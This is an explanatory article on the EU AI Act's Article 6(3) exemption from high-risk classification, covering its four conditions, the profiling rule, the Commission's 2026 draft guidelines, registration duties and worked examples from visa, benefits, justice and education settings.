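# The EU AI Act's exemption from high-risk status: the four conditions of Article 6(3) and the profiling rule

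## How the exemption works and what a provider must do to claim it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act prohibits a few practices and requires disclosure for some systems, such as chatbots. Its heaviest obligations, in Chapter III, concern high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers, who use the system professionally, also have duties.

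Whether a system is high-risk often depends on what it is for. Annex III of the Act is a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes screening job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. Yet some software used for these purposes only turns scans into text or sorts incoming forms. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system meets one of four conditions and does not profile people. The provider decides this itself, without prior approval. The fullest official account of the exemption is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which call it the "filter mechanism".

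### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's online text, *Article 6*, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software in a medical device is a typical case. Article 6(2) covers the systems listed in Annex III.

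The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. It does not apply to systems classified through the product route, as the European Commission confirms in paragraph 87 of the draft guidelines. The likely reason is that the product route is already limited to products that need a third-party assessment, while Annex III classifies systems by purpose. A purpose such as recruitment covers both a tool that ranks candidates and one that renames their attachments. A system covered by both routes remains high-risk under the product route even if it meets one of the Article 6(3) conditions.

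In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to narrow the product route but left the wording of Article 6(3) unchanged. Under the narrower product route, for instance, AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

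### The text of Article 6(3)

The provision opens with a general test. A system in Annex III is not high-risk where it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53, the passage in the Act's preamble that gives the reasons for the exemption, explains material influence as an effect on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether a human or a machine takes it. The general test applies where the system meets any of four conditions, under which the provider intends it to:

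- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as a drafted text;
- (c) detect decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier ones, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- (d) perform a preparatory task, such as indexing files, for an assessment relevant to an Annex III use.

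A listed system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling is, roughly, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour.

All four conditions depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as shown by the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. The provider must settle the purpose before the system goes on the market, and the European Commission adds that it makes no difference whether anyone has used the system yet. This gives the provider a good deal of control over the classification, but its sales material also counts. If it promises in a brochure that the system will pick out the best candidates, that promise is evidence of the intended purpose, even if the manual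 describes a filing tool.

Under Article 25, a deployer who puts an exempted system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on a provider's obligations. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, warn of known failure modes and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

### How the Commission reads the conditions

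In the part on general principles of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission held a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It then missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 set by Article 6(5), as the privacy professionals' association IAPP recounts in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments.

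Comments on the Commission's draft guidelines were at first due by 23 June. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the period to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, also gives 23 July. The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026, but market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check AI systems against the Act, will probably start from them.

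Paragraphs 84 to 90 set out the general rules of interpretation. The four conditions are exhaustive, and meeting any one of them is enough. The Commission concludes that providers must interpret the exemption strictly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, among other things. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

The Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive, but the text is less clear than it suggests. The general test applies "where any" of them is fulfilled, and the word "only" does not appear. A provider might therefore argue that it can skip the list and prove the absence of significant risk directly, for example with test results. The best counterargument is Article 6(6), which empowers the Commission to add or modify conditions when there is concrete and reliable evidence of Annex III systems that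 pose no significant risk. The power to add conditions would have little point if such systems were already exempt. A harmless system that meets none of the four conditions is therefore high-risk until the Commission adds or changes a condition to cover it.

Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete a condition if evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection, and Article 6(8) bars any amendment that would lower that level overall. Parliament or the Council can block any amendment within three months of notification, and they can extend that period by another three months.

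Paragraph 88 of the draft is harder to follow. The Commission writes that there is no separate or independent assessment of risk beyond the conditions, and that a system that meets one of them may be exempt even though certain risks remain. A few lines later, it adds that the conditions must be read in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. If the provider has to check for material influence anyway, it is unclear which assessment the provider can skip under the first statement.

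The two can be reconciled if material influence is used to interpret the conditions, as a guide to how broadly to read words such as "narrow" and "preparatory". The Commission accepts that checking applications for missing fields, so that an office can return them for completion, could be a narrow procedural task. If the tool also judged whether the attached evidence was convincing, its output would bear on the substance of the decision, and the task could no longer reasonably be called procedural. The provider can reach that conclusion from the condition itself, without a second test. On this view, considering material influence can narrow a condition, but it cannot exempt a system that meets none of the four.

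Even so, the principle cannot apply equally strictly to all four conditions. The Commission allows, in paragraph 99, that a pattern-detecting system under condition (c) may inform a human review that then influences or replaces the earlier assessment. Such a system affects the outcome in the ordinary sense. A strict ban on material influence would leave condition (c) with very little to cover, so the human review has to be the safeguard there.

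The draft comes closest to making material influence a free-standing test where several systems work together. Under paragraph 90, a component that meets a condition on its own still loses the exemption if it forms part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Under paragraph 75, the Commission treats the combined configuration as a single AI system, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a ranking tool into components that look harmless separately. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI components coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Components that are genuinely separable and do not feed such outputs remain eligible. Paragraph 90 omits some of these qualifications when it mentions agentic systems, and it refers the reader to paragraph 72, which concerns something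 else. The final version will need to correct this. Until then, a careful provider would document both why a condition applies and why the output does not materially influence the decision.

### Why a human reviewer is not enough

In paragraphs 70 and 71, the European Commission rejects the argument that a system can be exempt because a person approves every result. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system falls within Annex III. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can hardly use that oversight to prove that the requirement does not apply.

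Human involvement counts only as evidence of what task the software performs. If officials read every application in full and the software only puts the pages in order, the officials' work helps show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory. If the software ranks candidates and a recruiter clicks through the ranking, the software is still evaluating candidates, even if the recruiter signs off on the result. Condition (c) differs slightly from the other three because its wording includes proper human review.

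### Where the exemption came from

The Commission published its proposal for the Act in 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. The proposal contained no exemption, so every system in Annex III was high-risk. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in its position of December 2022, for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision. In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object.

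In the negotiations of autumn 2023, the two sides agreed on a list of conditions and dropped prior notification. More than a hundred civil society organisations had already called for a return to the original rule, arguing that companies would be judging their own products and had every reason to be lenient. Parliament's legal service also found self-assessment hard to reconcile with the aim of the Act. The negotiators kept self-assessment but responded to these objections with a written assessment, a public register and checks after the event. The exemption's value as a safeguard depends on how well these measures work.

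### Claiming the exemption

Article 6(4) requires a provider claiming the exemption to document its assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and to give the documentation to a national authority on request. The Act does not prescribe what the documentation must contain, but in paragraph 115 of the draft the European Commission asks for four items: a description of the system's intended purpose, an explanation of why the system falls within Annex III, the condition or conditions that apply and why, and the reasons why the system does not perform profiling. The list does not include a risk analysis, which is consistent with the statement in paragraph 88 that no separate risk analysis takes place.

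The second item means that a provider claiming the exemption must first concede, in writing, that its system would otherwise be high-risk. A provider who argues instead that the system lies outside Annex III does not have to do the assessment or enter the system in the register. Providers of borderline systems may well come to favour that argument.

The provider or its authorised representative must then register both itself and the exempted system in the EU database before the system goes on the market or into service. This duty is in Article 49(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 49 Registration*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, which would have left only the internal document. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the deletion in their joint opinion of 20 January 2026.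 The European Parliament and Council kept the duty, and in Recital 22 of the amending regulation they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

They did cut what the provider has to enter. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* now requires, for exempted systems:

- contact details of the provider and of anyone acting for it;
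- the system's trade name;
- its intended purpose;
- the condition or conditions relied on;
- its status, for example on the market or recalled.

Two entries no longer appear: a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and the member states where the system is available. Both were in the earlier version that the civil liberties group Statewatch reproduces in *Annex II*.

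Losing the summary of grounds matters more. Someone who looks up an exempted benefits tool can see which condition its provider relies on, such as the preparatory-task condition, and compare it with the tool's stated purpose. But the provider's explanation of why the tool meets that condition is in its own files, which only authorities can demand to see. In paragraph 116 of the draft guidelines, the Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, but it wrote this in May 2026, when entries still included the summary. A buyer who wants the reasoning now has to ask the provider for it.

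If an authority doubts the claim, it may evaluate the classification under Article 80, require the provider to bring the system into line with the high-risk requirements and request corrective action. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those requirements, it can impose penalties under Article 99. An honest mistake should therefore lead first to an order to comply. Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the cap is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps".

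The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole competence over most systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or a company in the same group. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Where it has sole competence, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would test a claim to the exemption.

### Duties that fall away and rules that remain

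An exempted system does not have to meet the Chapter III requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. Its deployers are also exempt from their duties for high-risk systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Without the exemption, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of credit-scoring and insurance systems must carry out this assessment before first use.

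The exemption also removes a right to an explanation from people affected by decisions. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision has a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in it, but only if the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III. An applicant refused a benefit by an official who used an exempted tool has no such right under the Act. There should be little to explain if the provider classified the tool correctly, because the tool did not shape the outcome. But people affected by a misclassified tool need the explanation most and are poorly placed to discover the mistake. They can still complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

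Other legal obligations still apply in full. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply whatever the risk class, as do the transparency duties in Article 50 for chatbots and synthetic content. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff, though the Omnibus softened this duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs any personal data the system handles, and its Article 22 limits decisions based solely on automated processing. The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

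### When the rules start to apply

The European Parliament and Council postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 6 is in Section 1. The registration duty is in Section 5, as the European Commission's *Article 49* shows, and its date did not change. Read literally, the rules have required providers to register exempted systems since August 2026, more than a year before the exemption applies. The more sensible reading is that nobody can conclude that a system is not high-risk "according to Article 6(3)" until Article 6(3) applies, so registration in practice also starts in December 2027. The amended Article 113, which fixes the dates, does not settle which reading is correct.

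Some providers will not need the exemption for a while, because under the amended Article 111 the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If at least one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

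## Narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks

Providers of file-handling software will mostly rely on condition (a), the narrow procedural task, or condition (d), the preparatory task. In paragraph 104 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes the two by timing. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment, whereas a procedural task may take place during it, as long as it is clearly defined and limited in scope. A procedural task that comes before the assessment and is preparatory in nature can meet both conditions.

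Procedural and preparatory tasks differ in more than timing. In its chapter on migration, the European Commission treats a check for missing fields in a visa file as procedural rather than preparatory, because the check does not prepare or structure any substantive content for the examination. Transcribing an asylum interview does prepare such content, so it comes under condition (d). Roughly, condition (a) depends on how little the software does, while condition (d) depends on how far its output is from the decision. A provider who is unsure which condition fits can document both.

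### Sorting and judging

Recital 53 gives three examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. In paragraph 92, the European Commission adds that the condition may cover systems that categorise data or change its format, structure, presentation or metadata. A school or university could use such a system to sort applications by the grade or level each person has applied for. The level is already on the form, and the software does not assess whether the applicant is suitable.

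Under paragraph 93, condition (a) does not cover a system that makes a value judgement about material relevant to the decision, for example by labelling it "useful" or "less useful" to the official, or by scoring or ranking it. If the school's software sorted the same applications into "strong" and "weak", it would not qualify, even though the school had fixed those categories in advance, because each label would be a partial answer to the question that the admissions staff have to decide.

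The technical difficulty of the task matters much less. One of the European Commission's examples from the justice chapter is a system that uses patterns in earlier case law to sort incoming court claims by type, such as contract law or inheritance. This takes a fair amount of interpretation, yet the Commission would exempt the system under both (a) and (d), presumably because the type of case has little bearing on who should win. The system would lose the exemption if it also recommended whether the court should admit the case, unless it made only technical checks. Later review by court staff would not restore the exemption. A far simpler program that ranked benefit claims by declared income could more easily fail to qualify, if income decides entitlement.

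### The visa file, feature by feature

The European Commission's most detailed example for condition (a) is a tool that handles visa files. The Commission lists what the tool may do and what it must not do, and adds a similar tool that flags incomplete forms. Most of the forbidden features are ones that a vendor might plausibly add in a later version:

| What the exempt tool does | An addition that would end the exemption |
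|---|---|
| Scans each file and converts it into text for indexing | Labels material "useful" or "less useful" |
| Puts each item in a fixed folder, such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" | Ranks the items by their value as evidence |
| Marks exact duplicates as duplicates | Filters out or hides documents |
| Flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them | Suggests next steps in the case or assesses credibility |

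Sorting documents into the folders is harmless because the folders describe only each document's type. A bank statement goes under "supporting evidence" whether or not it helps the applicant. In the migration chapter, the European Commission repeats the point for case files generally, saying that the tool may apply predefined labels for storage and retrieval but may not rank materials by importance or omit any.

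The restriction to exact duplicates matters because a tool that treated nearly identical documents as one would be making a judgement about their content. Two payslips for the same month may differ only in the amount, and that difference may be what the official most needs to see. Marking duplicates is also safer than removing them, since the official can still open a document that the software has marked wrongly.

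Despite the ban on suggesting next steps, software may return an incomplete form, because a missing signature is a defect of form. Proposing a request for a second bank statement is different because it implies that the first one was not convincing enough. The European Commission similarly allows tools that assign visa files to staff to use public and objective criteria, but not to determine which procedural track applies to the application. Sending an applicant to a payment page can also qualify when a visa agreement fixes the fee for that person's country and the software has nothing to assess.

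### Preparing a decision without making it

Condition (d) allows more elaborate processing, but only to prepare for a later assessment. Recital 53 requires the output's possible impact on that assessment to be "very low" and gives indexing, searching and linking data as examples. According to paragraph 107, the decisive factor in any field is the task's role in the decision-making process and its proximity to the final human decision. Role should probably count for more than proximity in time, because a fraud score calculated months before a decision can settle the case, while a translation received an hour before may bring the official no closer to an answer.

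In paragraph 108, the European Commission judges whether a task is preparatory by the system's output. General or supplementary information that supports an official's assessment can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because the system would then play a decisive role. The Commission's example is a tool for officials who decide on matters such as public benefits. It gives them references to the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and possibly internal guidelines. It could be exempt because it neither analyses nor evaluates the case.

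The example does not specify how the tool selects the relevant provisions. If it lists the rules on housing benefit because the official has opened a housing benefit claim, it has not examined the applicant's circumstances. If it processes the file, finds that the applicant spent three months abroad and brings up the rule on absences, it has done some of the legal analysis. The European Commission draws this distinction for courts. A system that selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case and suggests how they apply is high-risk and cannot be exempt, whereas one that searches by keyword or general area of law is only a search engine. The benefits tool should therefore be exempt only when it selects provisions by the type of claim.

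Paragraph 108 is also worded too narrowly. Taken literally, it treats output that informs an official's assessment as preparatory only if the output is general, but several exempt examples in the migration chapter produce output about one particular person. The European Commission exempts as preparatory a system that transcribes and translates an asylum interview and writes a neutral summary for the file. It also exempts one that extracts location metadata from a person's electronic devices to show the route they travelled, if it presents every item without preferring one to another. Neither system evaluates the material, and whether a system does so would be a better test than whether its output is general.

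Each of these tools has a similar version that is high-risk. Phone analysis that validates the applicant's account of the route assesses evidence, so the European Commission treats it as high-risk. A tool that compares statements performs a narrow procedural task if it only highlights where the wording of two interviews differs, but not if it says which differences cast doubt on the applicant. Even a tool that only extracts a named person's movements might fall under the separate rule on profiling.

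Of the exempt examples, summaries have the weakest claim to the exemption, because writing one involves deciding what is important enough to include. The European Commission denies the exemption to a summariser that adds elements missing from the applicant's statements, assesses credibility or links the statements to the applicable law. Language models sometimes add details that nobody mentioned. The condition depends on intended purpose, so an occasional mistake may not rule out the exemption, but a provider who knows that it happens regularly will find it hard to call the summaries neutral. The Commission is more cautious about courts, where a tool that selects the key arguments from transcripts may well be high-risk.

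According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital rights organisation CDT Europe argued that some examples in the draft wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. It also argued that the guidelines should give more weight to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The criticism of the examples does not apply to most of those under (a) and (d), because they depend on what the software does and not on who checks it. The court tool that recommends admissibility, for example, is high-risk despite the later review. But automation bias is a problem for summaries, because an official with forty files may read only the summary, and the Commission does not require anyone to go back to the transcript.

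### A search tool that orders what the official reads first

Search is harder to classify than the Commission's clear examples. A benefits official might use a tool that searches an applicant's file and lists the results in order. Searching is a preparatory task under Recital 53, but scoring or ranking input data is likely to rule out condition (a) under paragraph 93, and nearly every modern search engine scores documents to order the results.

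Timing is a further problem. The tool's function fits condition (d), but that condition covers only what happens before the assessment, and the official will usually search while assessing the claim. The timing suits condition (a), but paragraph 93 seems to exclude one of the tool's features from that condition. If both points in the draft are meant strictly, few search tools could be exempt, and the mention of searching in Recital 53 would have little effect.

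The European Commission does not apply them that strictly in its own examples. It counts a search engine for published case law, used by courts and the public, as a narrow procedural task, even though the engine handles questions in ordinary language and summarises the results. The visa tool must not rank "in a manner that evaluates", which implies that some ranking is acceptable. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, likewise lists as exempt a system that organises information in CVs to make recruiters' searches easier.

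The best way to separate the cases is by what determines the order of the documents. Sorting by date or document type raises no problem. If the official types "rental contract" and the tool lists the documents that match those words most closely, the official's query determines the order, and the tool should normally be exempt. If the tool opens each file with the evidence it ranks as most important at the top, the order depends on the tool's own assessment of the case. This closely matches the situation in paragraph 399, on asylum and visa applications, under which a system that uses the substance of a live case to prioritise evidence materially influences the examination. The same reasoning should hold for benefits.

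Between these two cases, whether a search tool qualifies for the exemption depends largely on its design. If an official searches for "documents showing that the applicant can work", a tool that ranks the results by how strongly they support that statement is weighing evidence, even though a person wrote the query. A tool that learns from past files which documents officials found helpful is in effect labelling documents "useful" again. A tool that shows only the first ten results, with no way to reach the rest, comes close to hiding documents. A provider who wants the exemption should keep the whole file accessible, match results to the query alone and say so in the instructions. Even then, the claim rests on an analogy between the applicant's documents and case law, which is not evidence about an applicant, so it is less secure than the claim for a tool that sorts files into folders.

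Some search tools may not need the exemption at all. In paragraph 421, the European Commission considers that advanced search tools for judges generally fall outside Annex III, because retrieving sources is not the same as interpreting them. Yet its case-law search engine falls within Annex III and is exempt, so the provider still has to meet documentation and registration requirements. The Commission should explain why it classifies two such similar tools differently.

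### Several components, one system

Conditions (a) and (d) apply to a component separately only if it operates on its own, since paragraph 75 treats components that together materially influence a decision as one system. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that helps judges handle large numbers of similar claims. It first extracts the facts of each claim and groups claims that follow the same pattern. It then searches earlier decisions for similar cases and lines of reasoning, and suggests passages for the judgment based on how those cases ended. A product that only extracted facts and grouped claims could be exempt as preparatory, but this step is not exempt within the full system because the grouping helps determine what the system suggests to the judge.

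The other component does not have to be AI. In an example from border control, an AI module calculates travellers' overstay rates by route and season. A rule-based program then applies those rates to named travellers and flags some of them for further checks. The AI module alone would not be high-risk and the rule-based program is not an AI system, but the European Commission classifies the combination as high-risk and rules out the exemption.

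Under paragraphs 76 and 400, a component counts as separable if the provider puts it into service independently, for instance as a stand-alone tool. If it is linked to a high-risk system, it must also not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. A text-recognition program meets both requirements if officials only read its output. If the text instead goes straight into a model that scores eligibility, the program feeds that score, even if the text itself is neutral.

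Taken literally, that could make even the simplest scanner high-risk because of what a customer connects to it. A more sensible reading is that the scanner and the scoring model together form one high-risk system, while the scanner sold separately keeps its exemption. On this reading, whoever assembles the system for that purpose is responsible for all of it. Paragraph 75 supports this reading because it refers to how the components "are configured". The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which governs responsibility between suppliers, and will have to settle the point there.

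Businesses complain mostly about the threshold for material influence. *EU AI Act Part 6*, a blog post from the AI software vendor Airia, asks what the term means in quantitative or functional terms. It contrasts a component that affects 5% of the information behind a decision with one that produces the decisive score. The request for a clearer functional standard is reasonable, but a percentage would not help much, because a single credibility flag may be a tiny part of a file and still decide the outcome. The post also asks for worked examples of borderline cases under conditions (a) and (d). The migration and justice chapters contain several, such as the comparison of interview statements, but none of them settles how a search tool may order an applicant's documents.

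The rule on combined systems also covers AI agents that work together. In a benefits office, for example, one agent might collect the documents, a second check that they are complete and a third recommend a decision. The first two would probably be exempt by themselves, because they only move and check files, but with the third they form a high-risk system. Even without the third agent, one that reads the evidence and chooses what to request next may be doing more than moving files, because it is steering the examination.

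In its statement of 20 July 2026 on the draft, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected that many agents only transfer information, handle documents or coordinate workflows, while people make the final decisions. It argued that such systems should not be presumed high-risk just because several AI components interact. Paragraph 75 already requires that the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but paragraph 90 is worded more loosely, so the chamber has a fair point about the drafting. Its argument that people make the final decisions is weaker, because human review does not change the task the agents perform.

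General-purpose assistants raise a related problem, since the same product may both sort documents and rank applicants. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples promote it. Under paragraph 400, if a single assistant steers the analysis of eligibility, a harmless function within it cannot be exempted separately.

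BSA, the trade association for business software companies, argues in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. This claim overstates the draft's effect, because limits that are clear and consistent across all the provider's materials do count under paragraph 12. BSA also wants contractual limits to count, and wants customers who put a general tool to a high-risk use to be responsible for that use. It is right that the Commission should give examples of sufficient wording. Until the Commission does, a company that wants to sell a document sorter to benefits offices will be in a safer legal position if it offers the sorter as a separate product than as one function of a general assistant.

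## Improving finished human work and detecting decision patterns

Conditions (b) and (c) cover software used after an official has done the work, such as drafting a letter or deciding a claim, whereas software that sorts and prepares files is used before or during the assessment. Under (b), the system may make the finished work clearer or more accurate but must not change its substance. Under (c), comparing a decision with earlier ones may lead to a different decision, as long as a person properly reviews the case first.

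### What counts as an improvement

In paragraph 94 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission divides condition (b) into three required elements: a person has completed an activity, the activity led to a result, and the AI system improves that result. According to Recital 53, the activity may itself be relevant to a high-risk use, so a letter refusing a benefit can qualify. The recital's example is software that polishes the language of documents people have already drafted, for instance to give them a more professional tone. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) described an earlier version of the condition as covering tools that only improve the quality of work, such as a smart grammar checker.

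The first element excludes software that does the work itself. If a caseworker types "refuse, income too high" and a language model writes the reasons, the model has produced most of the result and had little human work to improve. The case is less clear if the caseworker's notes already contain every finding and reason. A model that turns those notes into full sentences could still qualify, because the caseworker has done the reasoning. The work also need not be legally final, since the recital refers to drafts.

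The Act uses the word "improve" rather than "review", and the European Commission argues in paragraph 96 that the legislature chose it deliberately. Reviewing a decision can lead to setting it aside, whereas improving it means taking its conclusion as given. The system may therefore cause changes, but it may not reverse, fully revise or replace what the person did. The Commission also says that the system may "verify or refine" the work, which blurs the distinction because verifying is a large part of reviewing. The difference is probably that a system may point out a mistake in the work but may not produce its own answer.

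The improvement must also leave people's rights, protection, and legal and economic position unchanged. Even a language tool can exceed this limit, because small edits can have legal effects. For example, it might make a letter friendlier by changing "you must repay" to "you may wish to repay", or cut the paragraph on how to appeal.

The Commission's permitted examples are systems that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, link conclusions to the evidence for them, or convert content that a person has validated into another format, such as an accessible one. It contrasts these with a system that checks a decision, plan or construction and provides a substantially different solution. Suppose an official refuses a claim because the applicant has not lived in the country long enough. A tool that links this finding to the tenancy agreement in the file makes the decision easier to trace.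 If the tool instead uses the agreement to produce a finding that the applicant has lived in the country long enough, it has made its own assessment, even if the output is labelled a "suggested correction".

### An error that reverses the decision

The limit on changing people's legal position creates a problem when a tool finds a real mistake. Suppose a benefit is open to households with less than €1,600 a month, and an applicant and her partner earn €850 and €680. The official adds the wages up to €1,830 instead of €1,530 and refuses the claim. A checking tool flags that the total does not match the payslips, and the official corrects it and grants the benefit.

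Flagging errors is one of the permitted examples, but here the correction has completely changed the applicant's legal and economic position. If that change disqualified the tool, condition (b) would cover error checkers only when the errors they found did not affect the outcome, and no provider could know that in advance. Classification depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, so it makes more sense to look at the tool's output. This tool reports that two figures disagree. It does not assess whether the applicant is entitled to the benefit, and it would flag the same discrepancy if the correction meant she lost it. The official reopens the decision and applies the income limit again.

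This reading faces a good counterargument. Paragraph 96 extends the limit to people affected by decisions based on the output, which describes the official's correction rather well. Condition (b) also lacks the wording on human review that allows a changed outcome under (c), and a provider cannot make up for that by promising that an official will confirm every correction. The final guidelines should say that the limit concerns changes the system itself makes or proposes.

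Until then, the provider of an arithmetic checker would be wise to document condition (a) too. In its education chapter, the European Commission exempts a calculator that works out a student's weighted average grade as a narrow procedural task, and adding up two payslips is no harder. Condition (c) is less likely to apply, because a wrong sum is not a departure from a pattern of decisions.

The case for exemption weakens as the tool gets closer to deciding the outcome. A checker that displays "this household qualifies" offers a substantially different solution. A provider that markets its checker as a way to find wrongly granted benefits also has a weaker case, because the checker's purpose is then to change people's economic position, even if its flags are modestly worded.

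### Three uneven examples from education

The European Commission applies condition (b) three times in its education chapter. In the most convincing example, a tool checks a teacher-written exam for grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the marking scheme, and suggests revisions. The Commission exempts the tool because it does not alter the exam's core content, difficulty or educational intent, and because the teacher decides what to change. The provider still has to be careful, because clearing up an ambiguity can make a question easier.

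Another tool uses apprentices' performance records to analyse the recommendations that tutors have given them about advanced courses. It suggests how to improve the method, for example by considering additional factors or "alternative courses of action". The example fits the three elements poorly because the tool improves how tutors make future recommendations and leaves completed ones unchanged. If the alternatives are different courses for particular apprentices, the tool also proposes a materially different result, which paragraph 96 forbids. The example would work better if the Commission limited it to advice on method and explained how that improves an existing result.

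The remaining example is hard to defend. During an online test, a human proctor notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen, and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system, trained on known cheating behaviour, analyses the student's data and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, citing patterns such as unusual keystrokes. The proctor reads the report and may start an investigation.

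A suspicion is hardly a completed activity with a result, since the proctor turns to the system because the question is still open. The answer could also expose the student to sanctions. In the same chapter, the Commission treats a system that analyses student behaviour for signs of cheating during online exams as high-risk. The only clear difference is that in the exempt version a person became suspicious first and reads the report afterwards. CDT Europe's complaint that some examples wrongly let human oversight take a system out of the high-risk class applies well to this example. The system may also profile the student, which would rule out the exemption anyway. The European Commission says on its page for the draft that it may update the examples, and a provider should not build a product around this one.

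### The wording of condition (c)

Condition (c), which is hard to parse, requires that the system be intended to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from earlier ones. In the European Commission's online text of Article 6, the system must also not be "meant to replace or influence the previously completed human assessment, without proper human review".

Despite the comma before them, the words "without proper human review" must qualify "replace or influence". If the ban on influence were absolute, they would have no sensible function, because a system that could never influence the assessment would not need a reviewer. A comparison may therefore lead to a new decision only if a person properly reviews the case.

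The European Commission is inconsistent about human review. It leaves out the words on human review when it restates the condition in paragraph 97, but includes them in paragraphs 99 and 102. The education chapter has the same problem. One exempt tool in that chapter flags an instructor who suddenly gives low grades for work that used to earn high ones. The Commission says the tool is not meant to influence the completed assessment, but also that a human assessor may adjust the grades after investigating. These statements are compatible only if human review comes between the tool's flag and any change to the grades. In another exempt example, an institution analyses its admissions committee's past decisions to check that the process works and to improve later decisions. This example hardly raises the issue, because nobody needs to reopen a decision.

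Paragraph 98 also requires a narrow reading of "decision-making pattern". The pattern has to show how people take decisions on a specific subject over time. A system that looks for suspicious patterns in benefit claims would therefore not qualify, because it analyses claimants' behaviour rather than officials' decisions.

### Why (c) allows more, and the three limits

In paragraph 99, the European Commission accepts that condition (c) gives the system a more substantive role than the other conditions do. According to Recital 53, the risk is lower because the system follows an assessment that a person has already completed. If everyone ignores the tool, the person's decision stands. Allowing checks against earlier decisions is also useful in practice, because applicants may have no other way to find out that an official treated them more harshly than others in the same position.

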